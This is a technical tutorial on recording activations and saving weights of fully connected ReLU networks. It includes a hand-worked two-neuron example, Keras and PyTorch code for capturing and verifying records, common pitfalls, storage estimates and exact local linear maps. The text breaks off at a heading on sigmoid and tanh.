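# Recording activations and saving weights to explain fully connected neural networks after training

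## What the two records contain

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. It turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each thing the image might show. During training, an algorithm adjusts the constants step by step until the outputs fit a collection of examples with known answers. In a fully connected neural network, small computing units called neurons are arranged in layers, and every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent Health Care*, describe this as the most basic kind of network, one that engineers often attach to the end of other kinds to combine their results and produce the prediction. Fully connected networks are also core components of transformers, the design behind current language models.

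After a fully connected network has been trained, one can record its activations, which are the outputs of every neuron as the network processes an input, and save its weights, which are the constants that connect the neurons. Neither record involves guesswork, since both contain the numbers the computer itself works with, but those numbers may not explain the network's decisions. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou (2026) write in *From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks* that researchers have reached no definite consensus on how to interpret even these networks, which the paper counts as the simplest of the complex architectures. Part of the difficulty is that people mean different things by an explanation, as a small network worked by hand can show.

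### From an input to output scores

A neuron has one number, called a weight, for each incoming connection, and one more number, called a bias. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. The result is called the neuron's pre-activation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, its pre-activation is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87.

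The neuron then applies a nonlinear function to the pre-activation. The result is its activation, which it passes to the next layer. The most important such function here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls it the most popular choice because it is simple to implement and performs well on many tasks. With ReLU, the neuron above outputs 0.87. If its bias were −0.5, the pre-activation would be −0.13 and the output 0.

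A layer's weights form a matrix W, with one row for each neuron and one column for each incoming value, and its biases form a list b. If h is the list of activations from the previous layer (or the input itself, for the first layer), then the layer's pre-activations are z = Wh + b, and its activations are ReLU(z), with ReLU applied to each neuron separately. The letters vary between authors. Jurafsky and Martin write z for the pre-activation and a for the activation, as does *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), while Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou use z for the activation.

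The nonlinear function makes it worthwhile to have several layers. Without it, each layer would be a linear formula, and applying one linear formula to another gives a linear formula, so a hundred layers could do no more than one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the gain with exclusive-or, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that no single perceptron, an early type of neuron, can compute it. Two ReLU neurons in a middle layer are enough. If h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the output h₁ − 2h₂ is correct for all four combinations of inputs. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the middle-layer activations (1, 0), so everything the network computes afterwards is the same for both, and somebody who had only those activations could not tell which input had produced them.

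Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The output layer usually has no ReLU, so its values can be negative. In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the output layer has one neuron per class, and each neuron's value is the score for its class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the six scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become, after rounding, 0.055, 0.090, 0.0067, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.010. The order of the classes stays the same. Adding 10 to all six scores would not change the probabilities, so the scores hold a little more information than the probabilities, and a recording should include them.

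### Parameters and activations

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Once training ends, they stay the same for every input. The activations differ from one input to the next and are lost after the network processes an input unless someone stores them. A parameter file is therefore a record of the network itself. An activation record contains the stored activations of all layers for a set of inputs, so it records what the network computed for those inputs.

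The network of Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou illustrates the sizes of the two records. It has 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image), hidden layers of 400 and 100 neurons, and 10 output neurons. That makes 784 × 400 + 400 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 354,600 weights, or 355,110 parameters with one bias for each of the 510 neurons. Each image yields 510 activations, counting the output scores, so the activation record becomes the larger of the two at the 697th image. The two researchers tested their method on Fashion MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. An activation record for all of them would contain 35.7 million numbers.

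The parameters, however, determine the network's output for every possible image, and activations can be recorded for only a tiny fraction of those images. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 237 digits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022, Olah argues for studying parameters because they are a finite description of a function that has far too many possible inputs to go through. He compares the parameters to a compiled computer program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. He argues that the two have to be understood together, since a parameter describes how an earlier activation affects a later one and can't be interpreted until both activations are understood.

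The architecture, meaning the arrangement of the layers and the functions between them, is easy to forget when saving a network. In the same comparison, Olah likens it to the processor that a program runs on. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) includes the architecture in its definition of a network as a sequence of layers whose sizes fit together, each consisting of a matrix, a list of biases and an activation function. Someone who receives only the weights and biases, without knowing that the hidden layers use ReLU, cannot reproduce the outputs.

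Both records are used for post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training and does not change how the network is built or trained. In ante-hoc explanation, the designer makes the network easier to interpret from the start. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou cite the example of the B-cos operation, which replaces the ordinary weighted sum and, during training, pushes the weights to align with the input patterns that matter for the task. Their own method is close to the boundary between post-hoc and ante-hoc because it needs the weights from before training. To score an input, it replaces the trained weights attached to that input with their starting values and measures how the output changes. A file saved at the end of training does not contain those starting values, so anyone using the method must have kept them or be able to regenerate them.

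In this report, weight extraction means reading the parameters directly from a network one has access to. In security research, such as *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), the term means recovering parameters that cannot be read directly, using only the network's inputs and outputs.

### A network with two hidden neurons

A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons and one output:

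h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + 2h₂ − 2

The output has no ReLU. *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns* (2025) assumes the same for networks of any size. The parameter record contains nine numbers.

| Neuron | Weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 (from x₁), −1 (from x₂) | 0 |
| h₂ | −1 (from x₁), 1 (from x₂) | −1 |
| y | 1 (from h₁), 2 (from h₂) | −2 |

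Input A has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The pre-activation of h₁ is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and ReLU leaves it at 5. The pre-activation of h₂ is −3 + 1 − 1 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is 5 + 2 × 0 − 2 = 3.

Input B reverses the two values, so x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. h₁ has the pre-activation 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 and outputs 0, while h₂ has the pre-activation −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 and outputs 1. The network outputs 0 + 2 × 1 − 2 = 0.

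| Input | x₁ | x₂ | Pre-activations | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5 and −3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the network were a yes-or-no classifier, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), would turn y into the probability of yes. The sigmoid is the single-score form of softmax. Input A would get a probability of about 0.95, and input B would get exactly 0.5, meaning yes and no are equally likely.

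The parameter table is the same for A and B, but every hidden activation is different. For A, h₁ is on and h₂ is off, and for B the reverse is true. An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off.

An activation record in the strict sense leaves out the pre-activations, so the entry 0 for h₂ under input A does not show whether the neuron stayed off by a wide or narrow margin. Someone who also has the parameters can recalculate that margin from x₁ and x₂, and can rebuild the whole activation table from the inputs. Recovering the parameters from the activations is harder, because the activation of 5 for h₁ under input A fits both the true formula, 2x₁ − x₂, and x₁ + 2x₂. The architecture matters too, since without ReLU on the hidden neurons, the same nine parameters would give input B an output of −1 instead of 0.

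### Three things that "how did the network decide?" can mean

Somebody who asks how the network arrived at 3 for input A may want to know which arithmetic it carried out. The two records contain all of it. Twice 3 minus 1 is 5, the other neuron stays off, and 5 minus 2 is 3. The records are just as complete for the network with 355,110 parameters, but the arithmetic for a single image involves 354,600 multiplications, too many for anyone to read through. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Taken literally, that description already fits a saved parameter file together with the architecture. But the file is neither short nor written in terms that a person knows from elsewhere, so the aim has to include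 either brevity or familiar terms.

The same words may also mean "which inputs or neurons mattered?" This seems easy to answer for the neurons of the small network under input A, since multiplying each activation by its outgoing weight gives 5 for h₁ and 0 for h₂. It is harder to answer for the inputs. One way to find out whether x₂ = 1 raised or lowered the output is to replace it with another value. With x₂ = 0 the network outputs 4, so the actual value of 1 seems to have lowered the output by 1. With x₂ = 4 the network outputs 0, so the value of 1 seems to have raised it by 3. Both calculations are correct, and the records supply every number in them, but the person asking has to choose which value to compare with.

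Methods that give each input such a score are called attribution methods. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou describe two problems with attribution methods that replace input values. The replacement can add information of its own, as a black patch over part of a photograph does. It can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data, for which the network's response is a poor guide. They try to avoid both problems by using the weights from before training as the point of comparison instead.

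A third reading concerns what the neurons stand for. Suppose x₁ is the number of rooms in a flat and x₂ the number of people living there. Then h₂ is positive when the people outnumber the rooms by two or more, and it could fairly be called "crowding". If x₁ and x₂ are instead the home and away teams' goals in a football match, the same neuron responds to an away win by at least two goals. The parameters and the activations for inputs A and B are identical in both cases, so neither table gives a reason to prefer one name over the other. The name depends on what the inputs measure, which is not recorded in the network.

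In larger networks, knowing what the inputs measure may still not be enough. Olah compares the task to that of an engineer who can see a program's memory but not its variable names, and who must first work out which stretches of memory belong together. Neurons could serve as the variables if each responded to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah regards such neurons as a serious obstacle to understanding networks this way. He also says that "feature", the usual word for what a neuron or a combination of neurons might represent, is surprisingly hard to define.

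Weights are easiest to interpret in the first layer, where they connect directly to the inputs and can be drawn as a picture. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou did this for a network trained on printed digits. For some neurons, the weights formed shapes that the researchers matched to the digits 0 to 9. For others, they formed more abstract patterns, and two of the neurons shown had no visible pattern and, in the researchers' words, "unclear functionality". The researchers chose which neurons to show, so we can't tell from the pictures how common each case is. The weights of a second-layer neuron connect to 400 other neurons instead of to pixels, so drawing them as a picture would require knowing what those 400 neurons stand for.

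## How activations are captured and weights are saved

The software that runs a network computes every activation and holds every parameter in memory, so saving both takes only a few lines of code. Two widely used libraries are Keras, which runs on top of TensorFlow, JAX or PyTorch, and PyTorch itself. They return slightly different numbers by default, and several easy mistakes produce a record that looks normal but is wrong.

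### Recording in Keras

In Keras, you define a second model that shares the trained network's input and parameters but returns every layer's output, not only the last layer's. The Keras documentation calls this feature extraction. In the code below, `model` is the trained network and `images` is an array with one row per image.

```python
import keras
import numpy as np

extractor = keras.Model(inputs=model.inputs,
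                        outputs=[layer.output for layer in model.layers])
outputs = extractor.predict(images)

record = {}
for layer, output in zip(model.layers, outputs):
    record[layer.name + "_output"] = output
    if isinstance(layer, keras.layers.Dense):
        weights, biases = layer.get_weights()
        record[layer.name + "_weights"] = weights
        record[layer.name + "_biases"] = biases
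np.savez("record.npz", **record)
```

For a fully connected layer, which Keras calls `Dense`, `get_weights` returns the weight matrix first and the biases second, according to the Keras reference. The `predict` command processes the images in batches, so it can handle sets too large to process at once. The method requires a network that uses each layer exactly once. It fails on networks whose computation is written as free-form code (in Keras, a subclass that overrides `call`).

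Keras also has its own file formats. The command `model.save("network.keras")` saves the architecture, the parameters, the training settings and the state of the optimizer, which is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training. `model.save_weights("network.weights.h5")` saves only the parameters, so anyone who loads that file has to supply code for the same architecture.

### Recording in PyTorch

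PyTorch users usually capture activations with a forward hook, a function that they attach to a layer and that runs each time the layer has computed its output. The hook receives the layer, its inputs and its output, according to PyTorch's *Module* reference page.

```python
import torch

record, handles = {}, []

def make_hook(name):
    def hook(layer, inputs, output):
        record[name + ".in"] = inputs[0].detach().cpu().clone()
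        record[name + ".out"] = output.detach().cpu().clone()
    return hook

for name, layer in model.named_modules():
    if isinstance(layer, torch.nn.Linear):
        handles.append(layer.register_forward_hook(make_hook(name)))

model.eval()
with torch.no_grad():
    scores = model(images)
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()

torch.save(record, "activations.pt")
torch.save(model.state_dict(), "parameters.pt")
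```

The hook stores both the input and the output of each `Linear` layer, PyTorch's fully connected layer, because a hook can't always capture the ReLU output directly. For example, the network in the official PyTorch tutorial *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) applies ReLU as a plain function, so there is no ReLU layer to attach a hook to. The hook instead records the ReLU outputs as the input to the next fully connected layer.

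Two mistakes can spoil the recording without causing an error message. If the hook returns a value, PyTorch replaces the layer's output with that value, and the rest of the network computes with it. If the network's code runs a layer with `self.fc1.forward(x)` instead of `self.fc1(x)`, PyTorch skips that layer's hook, and the record has no entry for the layer. The code above also assumes that all the images fit into one batch. With several batches, the user has to save the record after each one because the next batch overwrites it.

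The `state_dict` in the last line is a Python dictionary that maps each layer's name to its parameters. In Inkawhich's example, the last three layers have weight matrices of 120 by 400, 84 by 120 and 10 by 84, each with a list of biases. The dictionary does not contain the architecture, so anyone who loads it must first rebuild the network from its code. PyTorch can also save the whole model in one command, but Inkawhich points out that the file stores only a path to the code that defines the network, so it may no longer load if somebody reorganises that code.

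### What to store with the numbers

An activation of 5 means little unless the reader knows which image produced it. The record therefore needs to include the inputs, or at least an identifier for each one, in the same order as the activations. Training software usually shuffles the data, so this order is easy to lose. Keras, for example, reshuffles the training images before every pass through them unless the user turns this off.

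The record should also include labels and predictions. Comparing them separates the images that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong, and the saved predictions make it possible to check later whether a reloaded network still gives the same answers. Naming each layer in the code keeps the names the same when someone rebuilds the network in the same session. Otherwise, Keras numbers the layers automatically (`dense`, `dense_1` and so on), and the numbers can change.

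Preprocessing is part of the computation, just as the first layer is. In *Refining Neural Network Interpretability through Activation Modification Techniques*, Mammadova (2025) resized brain scans to 150 by 150 pixels with three colour values per pixel, divided every value by 255 and put the results in a single list of 67,500 numbers. If someone later leaves out the division, the network receives values 255 times too large and still produces activations, without any warning.

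One should also record the library versions and the number format. Inkawhich mentions that PyTorch changed its standard file format in version 1.6, although newer versions can still read the old one.

### Common errors

Some layers compute differently during training than afterwards. Dropout, a technique against memorising the training examples, sets randomly chosen activations to zero and enlarges the others to compensate. If the network with two hidden neurons from the previous section had dropout with a probability of one half, the activation of h₁ for input A would be 0 or 10 instead of 5, and the output would be −2 or 8 instead of the correct 3. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values by their mean and spread. In training mode it calculates these from the current batch, so an image's activations depend on which other images are in the batch. After training it should use running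 averages stored in the network.

In PyTorch, `model.eval()` switches dropout and batch normalization layers to evaluation mode, and Inkawhich warns that results are inconsistent without it. In Keras, `predict` does this automatically, but dropout stays on if the programmer wrote `training=True` into the network itself. Setting a dropout layer's `trainable` attribute to false does not turn dropout off either, since that attribute only determines whether training may change the layer's parameters. Batch normalization's running averages also need to be saved. PyTorch includes them in the `state_dict`, but saving only the contents of `model.parameters()` leaves them out.

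Pre-activations are also easy to confuse with activations, because PyTorch and Keras place the nonlinear function differently. The formula on PyTorch's *Linear* reference page contains only the weighted sum and the bias, so a hook on such a layer records pre-activations. In Keras' *Dense layer*, the nonlinear function is part of the layer if the user has specified one. For input A, a hook on the hidden layer of the small network would record 5 and −3 in PyTorch, while the Keras extractor would return 5 and 0. A negative value cannot have come out of a ReLU, but a list without negative values may still contain pre-activations. In a Keras classifier whose last layer includes softmax, the extractor returns probabilities, so the user has to recalculate the scores from the activations and parameters of the last two layers.

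A hook can also end up with the wrong values when a layer overwrites its input to save memory. A standard network in one of the PyTorch tutorials uses `ReLU(inplace=True)`, which writes its results over the pre-activations instead of into new memory. If a hook stores only a reference to the pre-activations, the recorded values 5 and −3 become 5 and 0 when the ReLU runs. The `clone()` in the code above prevents this by making a copy. Inkawhich explains that `state_dict` similarly refers to the network's current parameters, so a variable meant to preserve the best version found during training keeps changing as training continues. Writing the parameters to disk or copying them with `deepcopy` preserves that version.

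The libraries also arrange the weight matrix in opposite ways. PyTorch has one row per neuron, like the matrix W in the previous section, and Keras has one column per neuron. A layer with 20 inputs and 32 neurons therefore has a 20 by 32 matrix in Keras and a 32 by 20 matrix in PyTorch. Using the wrong arrangement usually causes an error message, but if the layer has as many inputs as neurons, such as 4,096 of each, the multiplication runs without an error and gives the wrong answer. A test on a small example may not reveal the mistake. The hidden-layer matrix of the network with two hidden neurons has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), which are also its columns, so both arrangements give the right answer.

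A hook stays attached until the user calls `remove()` on the handle that PyTorch returned for it. Until then, any new images that pass through the network overwrite the recorded activations or, if the hook adds to a list, fill up the memory. Running the same notebook cell twice attaches a second set of hooks. PyTorch also has a global hook that covers all layers at once, but its reference page, PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, restricts it to debugging and measuring performance.

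### Recomputing each layer

Most of these errors show up if one recalculates the network from the saved parameters and compares the results with the record. For a PyTorch network with three fully connected layers named `fc1`, `fc2` and `fc3`, and images already arranged as lists of numbers, the check looks like this:

```python
record = torch.load("activations.pt")
params = torch.load("parameters.pt", map_location="cpu")

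h = images.cpu()
for name in ["fc1", "fc2", "fc3"]:
    torch.testing.assert_close(record[name + ".in"], h,
                               rtol=1e-4, atol=1e-5)
    z = h @ params[name + ".weight"].T + params[name + ".bias"]
    torch.testing.assert_close(record[name + ".out"], z,
                               rtol=1e-4, atol=1e-5)
    h = torch.relu(z)
```

The calculation starts from the images and never uses a recorded activation as input, so it can detect errors caused by dropout. If dropout changes a 5 to a 10, the next layer still multiplies the 10 correctly, and a check that started each layer from its recorded input would miss the error. For Keras, the formula is `h @ weights + biases`, without the `.T` that swaps rows and columns. A network with batch normalisation needs an extra step that applies the saved running averages.

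The numbers will rarely match to the last digit. Computers store these values with about seven significant digits, and according to the Keras documentation, even the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the sum slightly. On a graphics processor, which adds many numbers in parallel, that order can differ from one run to the next. The code therefore allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000 and a small absolute difference. Layers with very many inputs may need a wider margin, and so may recordings made with TensorFloat32, a faster number format with about three significant digits. Actual mistakes usually cause much larger differences, such as 10 instead of 5. On/off patterns are more sensitive to small differences than the activations are, because a pre-activation very close to zero may come out slightly positive in one calculation and slightly negative in the other, which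 switches the neuron from on to off while hardly changing its activation.

The check detects the wrong mode, a transposed matrix, values overwritten in place, images replaced through a forgotten hook, and a parameter file from a different stage of training. It cannot detect wrong preprocessing or labels in the wrong order, because the network's arithmetic is still correct when the images are badly prepared. To find those errors, one can calculate the accuracy from the recorded predictions and labels and compare it with the accuracy measured when the network was trained.

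### How much space the records take

The sizes of the activation and weight records depend on the shape of the network. Mammadova's brain tumour classifier, for instance, has 67,500 inputs, six hidden layers and four outputs.

| Layer | Neurons (activations per image) | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 | 512 | 34,560,512 |
| Hidden 2 | 256 | 131,328 |
| Hidden 3 | 128 | 32,896 |
| Hidden 4 | 64 | 8,256 |
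| Hidden 5 | 32 | 2,080 |
| Hidden 6 | 16 | 528 |
| Output | 4 | 68 |
| Total | 1,012 | 34,735,668 |

At four bytes per number, the parameters take up about 139 MB and the activations for one image about 4 KB. The first layer has 99.5% of the parameters, because each of its 512 neurons has a weight for each of the 67,500 inputs. The other six layers together need only 0.7 MB. According to Inkawhich, a checkpoint that also contains the optimizer's state is often two or three times as large as the parameters alone, which would be roughly 280 to 420 MB here. The optimizer's state is useful for continuing training but isn't needed to make predictions.

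A complete activation record for the 3,264 scans in the dataset would take up 13 MB, less than a tenth of the size of the parameter file. It would become larger than the parameter file only at the 34,324th image, compared with the 697th for the clothing classifier in the previous section. Each prepared image takes up 270 KB at four bytes per number, 67 times as much as its activations, and all of them together take up 881 MB. Keeping the original image files and the preprocessing code instead takes less space.

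### A database of neurons that are on or off

Recording a network repeatedly during training makes storage a more serious problem. *Inspecting Neural Networks with Queries*, by Paul, Quadir and colleagues, describes a 2026 prototype from the University of Houston that keeps the record small by storing a single bit for each neuron and data point, 1 if the neuron fired and 0 if it did not. It also stores the biases and the predictions, but no weights. The paper gives three reasons for leaving out the weights: they are the largest part of the network's state, they change little from one training step to the next, and a single weight is hard to interpret without the others.

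The prototype writes the data to PostgreSQL, a standard relational database, in five tables.

| Table | One row for each | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | training run | name, dataset, settings |
| Iteration | recorded training step | error on training and validation data, accuracy |
| Prediction | data point | true class, predicted class |
| Bias | neuron and recorded step | the bias |
| Activation | neuron, data point and recorded step | whether the neuron fired |

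Users then analyse the network with SQL database queries, so they do not have to change the training program for each new question. Paul and colleagues provide three queries. The first compares each neuron's bit for a data point with the bit from the previous recorded step and counts how often it flipped. The second selects the data points that the final network misclassified and lists the neurons in the last hidden layer that fired for more than half of them, separately for false positives and false negatives. The third sorts the neurons by bias into four equal groups and counts how many in each group are active (firing for at least 90% of data points), inactive (firing for fewer than 10%) or "oscillating" (anything in between).

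The researchers tested the prototype on three public datasets, each with two classes to tell apart.

| Dataset | Data points | Training time | Transfer to database | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD (network traffic) | 494,021 | 1,329 s | 208 s | 16% |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 100 s | 22 s | 22% |
| Pima Indians Diabetes | 768 | 2.7 s | 0.6 s | 22% |

Paul and colleagues attribute the low overhead to leaving out the weights, but they did not time a version that included them. For the Adult Income network, the weights would have made little difference. With 14 inputs, 224 hidden neurons and one output, a fully connected network can have at most 14,280 weights, however the neurons are divided among layers, and these take up 57 KB at four bytes each. The on/off bits of the 224 neurons for all 32,561 data points take up 912 KB per recorded step, and considerably more in the database, where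 every bit has its own row with five identifying numbers. Leaving out the weights saves a lot of space in a network like the brain tumour classifier, where the weights take up 139 MB and the on/off bits for all 3,264 images take up only 0.4 MB.

Paul and colleagues report that more than 91% of the 224 hidden neurons oscillated on Adult Income. They take this as a sign that training had not settled down, and suggest lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. But the figure may not be evidence of unstable training. The paper uses "oscillating" in two senses, and the figure seems to come from the third query, which concerns a single moment in training. Each of that query's four groups contains 56 neurons. The paper reports that 8.93% of the second group (five neurons) were inactive and 3.57% of the fourth (two neurons) were active. All the others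 counted as oscillating, so the share was 91.07% in the second group, 96.43% in the fourth and 100% in the other two, which matches the paper's statement that more than 91% oscillated and that some groups reached 100%. If the figure does come from this query, it only means that most neurons fired for some people in the dataset and not for others, as one would expect of neurons that distinguish between inputs.

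A neuron's bias alone is a poor guide to how often it fires, because firing also depends on its weights and inputs. Paul and colleagues treat a negative bias as a sign that a neuron fires less often, but on Adult Income all the inactive neurons were in the group with the second-lowest biases, and none were in the lowest. On the same dataset, the researchers report that a few neurons in the last hidden layer fired much more often for misclassified people than for correctly classified ones, and suspect that these neurons had memorised a misleading shortcut. The published query covers only the misclassified people, so the comparison must have required another query. The difference in firing rates also does not show that the neurons caused the errors. On KDD, different neurons fired for false positives than for false negatives, and on the small diabetes dataset the pattern was noisier. The researchers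 acknowledge that their results are mainly qualitative and that no controlled experiment has tested whether acting on them improves training.

Reducing an activation to one bit removes its size, and the prediction can depend on that size. In the network with two hidden neurons, input A gives h₁ = 5, h₂ = 0 and an output of 3. An input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and an output of −1. The database would store both as 1 and 0, although the probability of yes is 95% for the first and 27% for the second. Paul and colleagues mention the loss of magnitudes as a limitation and plan to store continuous activations and occasional copies of the weights. For a network as small as the one for Adult Income, saving the parameters once at the end of training would be enough to recalculate every final activation from the original data.

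## What can be calculated exactly from the records

Someone who has a network's parameters and activations, and has checked that they agree, can split any neuron's value into the contributions from the previous layer. For a ReLU network, they can also replace the whole network with one linear formula that holds for a given input and inputs close to it. Both calculations are exact, apart from rounding.

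### Contributions

A pre-activation is a sum, so one can list its terms:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Each product of a weight w and an activation h is one neuron's contribution to a neuron in the next layer. In the network with two hidden neurons, the output for input A is 5 + 0 − 2 = 3, where h₁ contributes 5, h₂ contributes 0, and the bias is −2. For input B, the output is 0 + 2 − 2 = 0. The formula works with any activation function because the network computes the sum before applying the function. In the first layer, the inputs take the place of the activations.

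A ReLU activation is never negative, so a nonzero contribution always has the same sign as its weight. A hidden neuron with a positive weight to the output can therefore raise the output or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The contribution is the product of activation and weight, and it is more informative than either factor alone. A large weight has no effect while the neuron is off, and doubling a neuron's activation while halving its outgoing weights does not change what the network computes (see the next section). Sanger's contribution analysis (1989) is based on these products.

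In a classifier, a neuron's contribution to a single score can be misleading, because a neuron that adds 5 to the score of every class doesn't change any probability. Subtracting the pullover weights from the coat weights and multiplying each difference by the neuron's activation shows why the network scored "coat" higher than "pullover".

A contribution can also differ from the effect of ablation, which means setting an activation to zero or another fixed value to see what changes. The two agree in the last layer, where setting h₁ to zero for input A lowers the output by exactly 5. In earlier layers, a ReLU can make them differ. If a neuron receives contributions of 5 and −3, it outputs 2. Removing the 5 lowers its output by only 2, because the ReLU turns the remaining −3 into 0.

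### One formula for the whole network

For a given input, ReLU does one of two things to each pre-activation: it multiplies it by 1 or by 0. The activation pattern shows which. One can write the pattern of a layer as a matrix D, with the ones and zeros along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The first layer's activations are then D₁(W₁x + b₁), where x is the input, and the second layer's pre-activations are

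W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂D₁W₁x + W₂D₁b₁ + b₂

This is again a matrix times x plus a list of constants. Each further layer multiplies both parts by its own mask and weights and adds its own bias. A network with L layers of weights therefore has the output W_eff x + b_eff, where

W_eff = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D₁W₁

b_eff = b_L + W_L D_(L−1) b_(L−1) + … + W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D₁b₁

Each bias passes through the same masks and weights as the signal leaving its layer. W_eff and b_eff together make up the local linear map.

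For input A, h₁ is on and h₂ is off, so the mask changes the output weights from (1, 2) to (1, 0). Multiplying these by the hidden layer's matrix, whose rows are (2, −1) and (−1, 1), gives (2, −1). The constant is 1 × 0 + 0 × (−1) − 2 = −2. Near A, the network therefore computes y = 2x₁ − x₂ − 2, which is 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 at A itself. For input B, the mask leaves (0, 2), and the formula becomes y = −2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4. Increasing x₁ raises the output near A and lowers it by the same amount near B.

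With the parameters saved as in the previous section, a few lines of PyTorch calculate the map for an image `x`:

```python
def local_map(x, params, names):
    W = params[names[0] + ".weight"]
    b = params[names[0] + ".bias"]
    for name in names[1:]:
        on = (W @ x + b > 0).float()
        W_next = params[name + ".weight"]
        b = W_next @ (on * b) + params[name + ".bias"]
        W = W_next @ (on[:, None] * W)
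    return W, b
```

For the clothing classifier with 355,110 parameters, the formula for one class score has 784 weights, one per pixel, and a constant. The function above needs about 90 times as many multiplications to find this formula as the network needs to process the image, because it also works out a formula for every hidden neuron. Someone who only wants the formula for one score can start at the output and multiply backwards, which takes about as much work as processing the image once. Libraries do this to calculate the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input. For a ReLU network, the gradient of a score is the matching row of W_eff.

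The exact calculation needs the masks. Mohsen, Warrell and colleagues leave them out in *Weight-based Neural Network Interpretability using Activation Tuning and Personalized Products*. They multiply the weight matrices together, take absolute values and multiply the result by the input. In the small network, the unmasked product is (0, 1), so x₁ gets a score of zero for every input, although it adds 6 to the output for input A. Mohsen and colleagues judged their method partly by whether it picked out inputs that doctors already consider important. When the task was to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital, two of the method's five top-ranked inputs were on a list of such inputs, or three if the researchers had also removed neurons during training. This tests whether the scores are plausible, but an input can be medically important without the network using it as the product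 suggests.

### Linear regions

All inputs with the same activation pattern share one formula, and together they form a linear region. The small network has four.

| h₁ | h₂ | Example (x₁, x₂) | Formula for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | A (3, 1) | 2x₁ − x₂ − 2 |
| off | on | B (1, 3) | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4 |
| on | on | (3, 5) | x₂ − 4 |
| off | off | (0, 0.5) | −2 |

Suppose x₁ increases from its value at B while x₂ stays at 3. The output falls from 0 to −1 as x₁ goes from 1 to 1.5, just as B's formula predicts. Then h₁ switches on, and the output stays at −1. At x₁ = 2, h₂ switches off and the output begins to rise, reaching 1 at x₁ = 3. B's formula gives −4 there, so although it is exact at B, it gives the wrong sign for the overall effect of raising x₁ from 1 to 3.

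The records also determine how far a formula reaches. Within a region, every hidden neuron's pre-activation is a linear formula of the inputs, so the neuron stays on (or off) only while the input is on one side of a flat boundary. The distance to that boundary is the size of the pre-activation divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of the neuron's effective weights. For B, h₁ has a pre-activation of −1 and the weights 2 and −1, so its boundary is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 away. The nearest boundary to A belongs to h₂ and is 3/√2 ≈ 2.1 away. Because a region lies on one side of each of its flat boundaries, it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its inputs.

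According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), the maximum number of regions typically grows exponentially with the number of layers and of input values, but only polynomially with the number of neurons per layer. For a particular image, this maximum is less useful than the distance to the nearest boundary. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports this distance for 10,000 randomly chosen inputs at various stages of training. The average distance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of neurons, but in a small network trained on handwritten digits, the distance varied over many orders of magnitude from one input to another.

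*Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) describes a way to count the neurons that might switch within a chosen distance of an input. If C neurons might switch, there are at most 2^C linear regions within that distance. For small distances the counts were low, and around some data points there was only one region. Later experiments, which *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* reviews, found that the number of regions near the training examples can drop rather suddenly late in training, while the network becomes harder to fool with small changes to its inputs. Because a local formula may or may not cover a useful range, one has to calculate the distance it covers for each input.

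### Sigmoid and tanh

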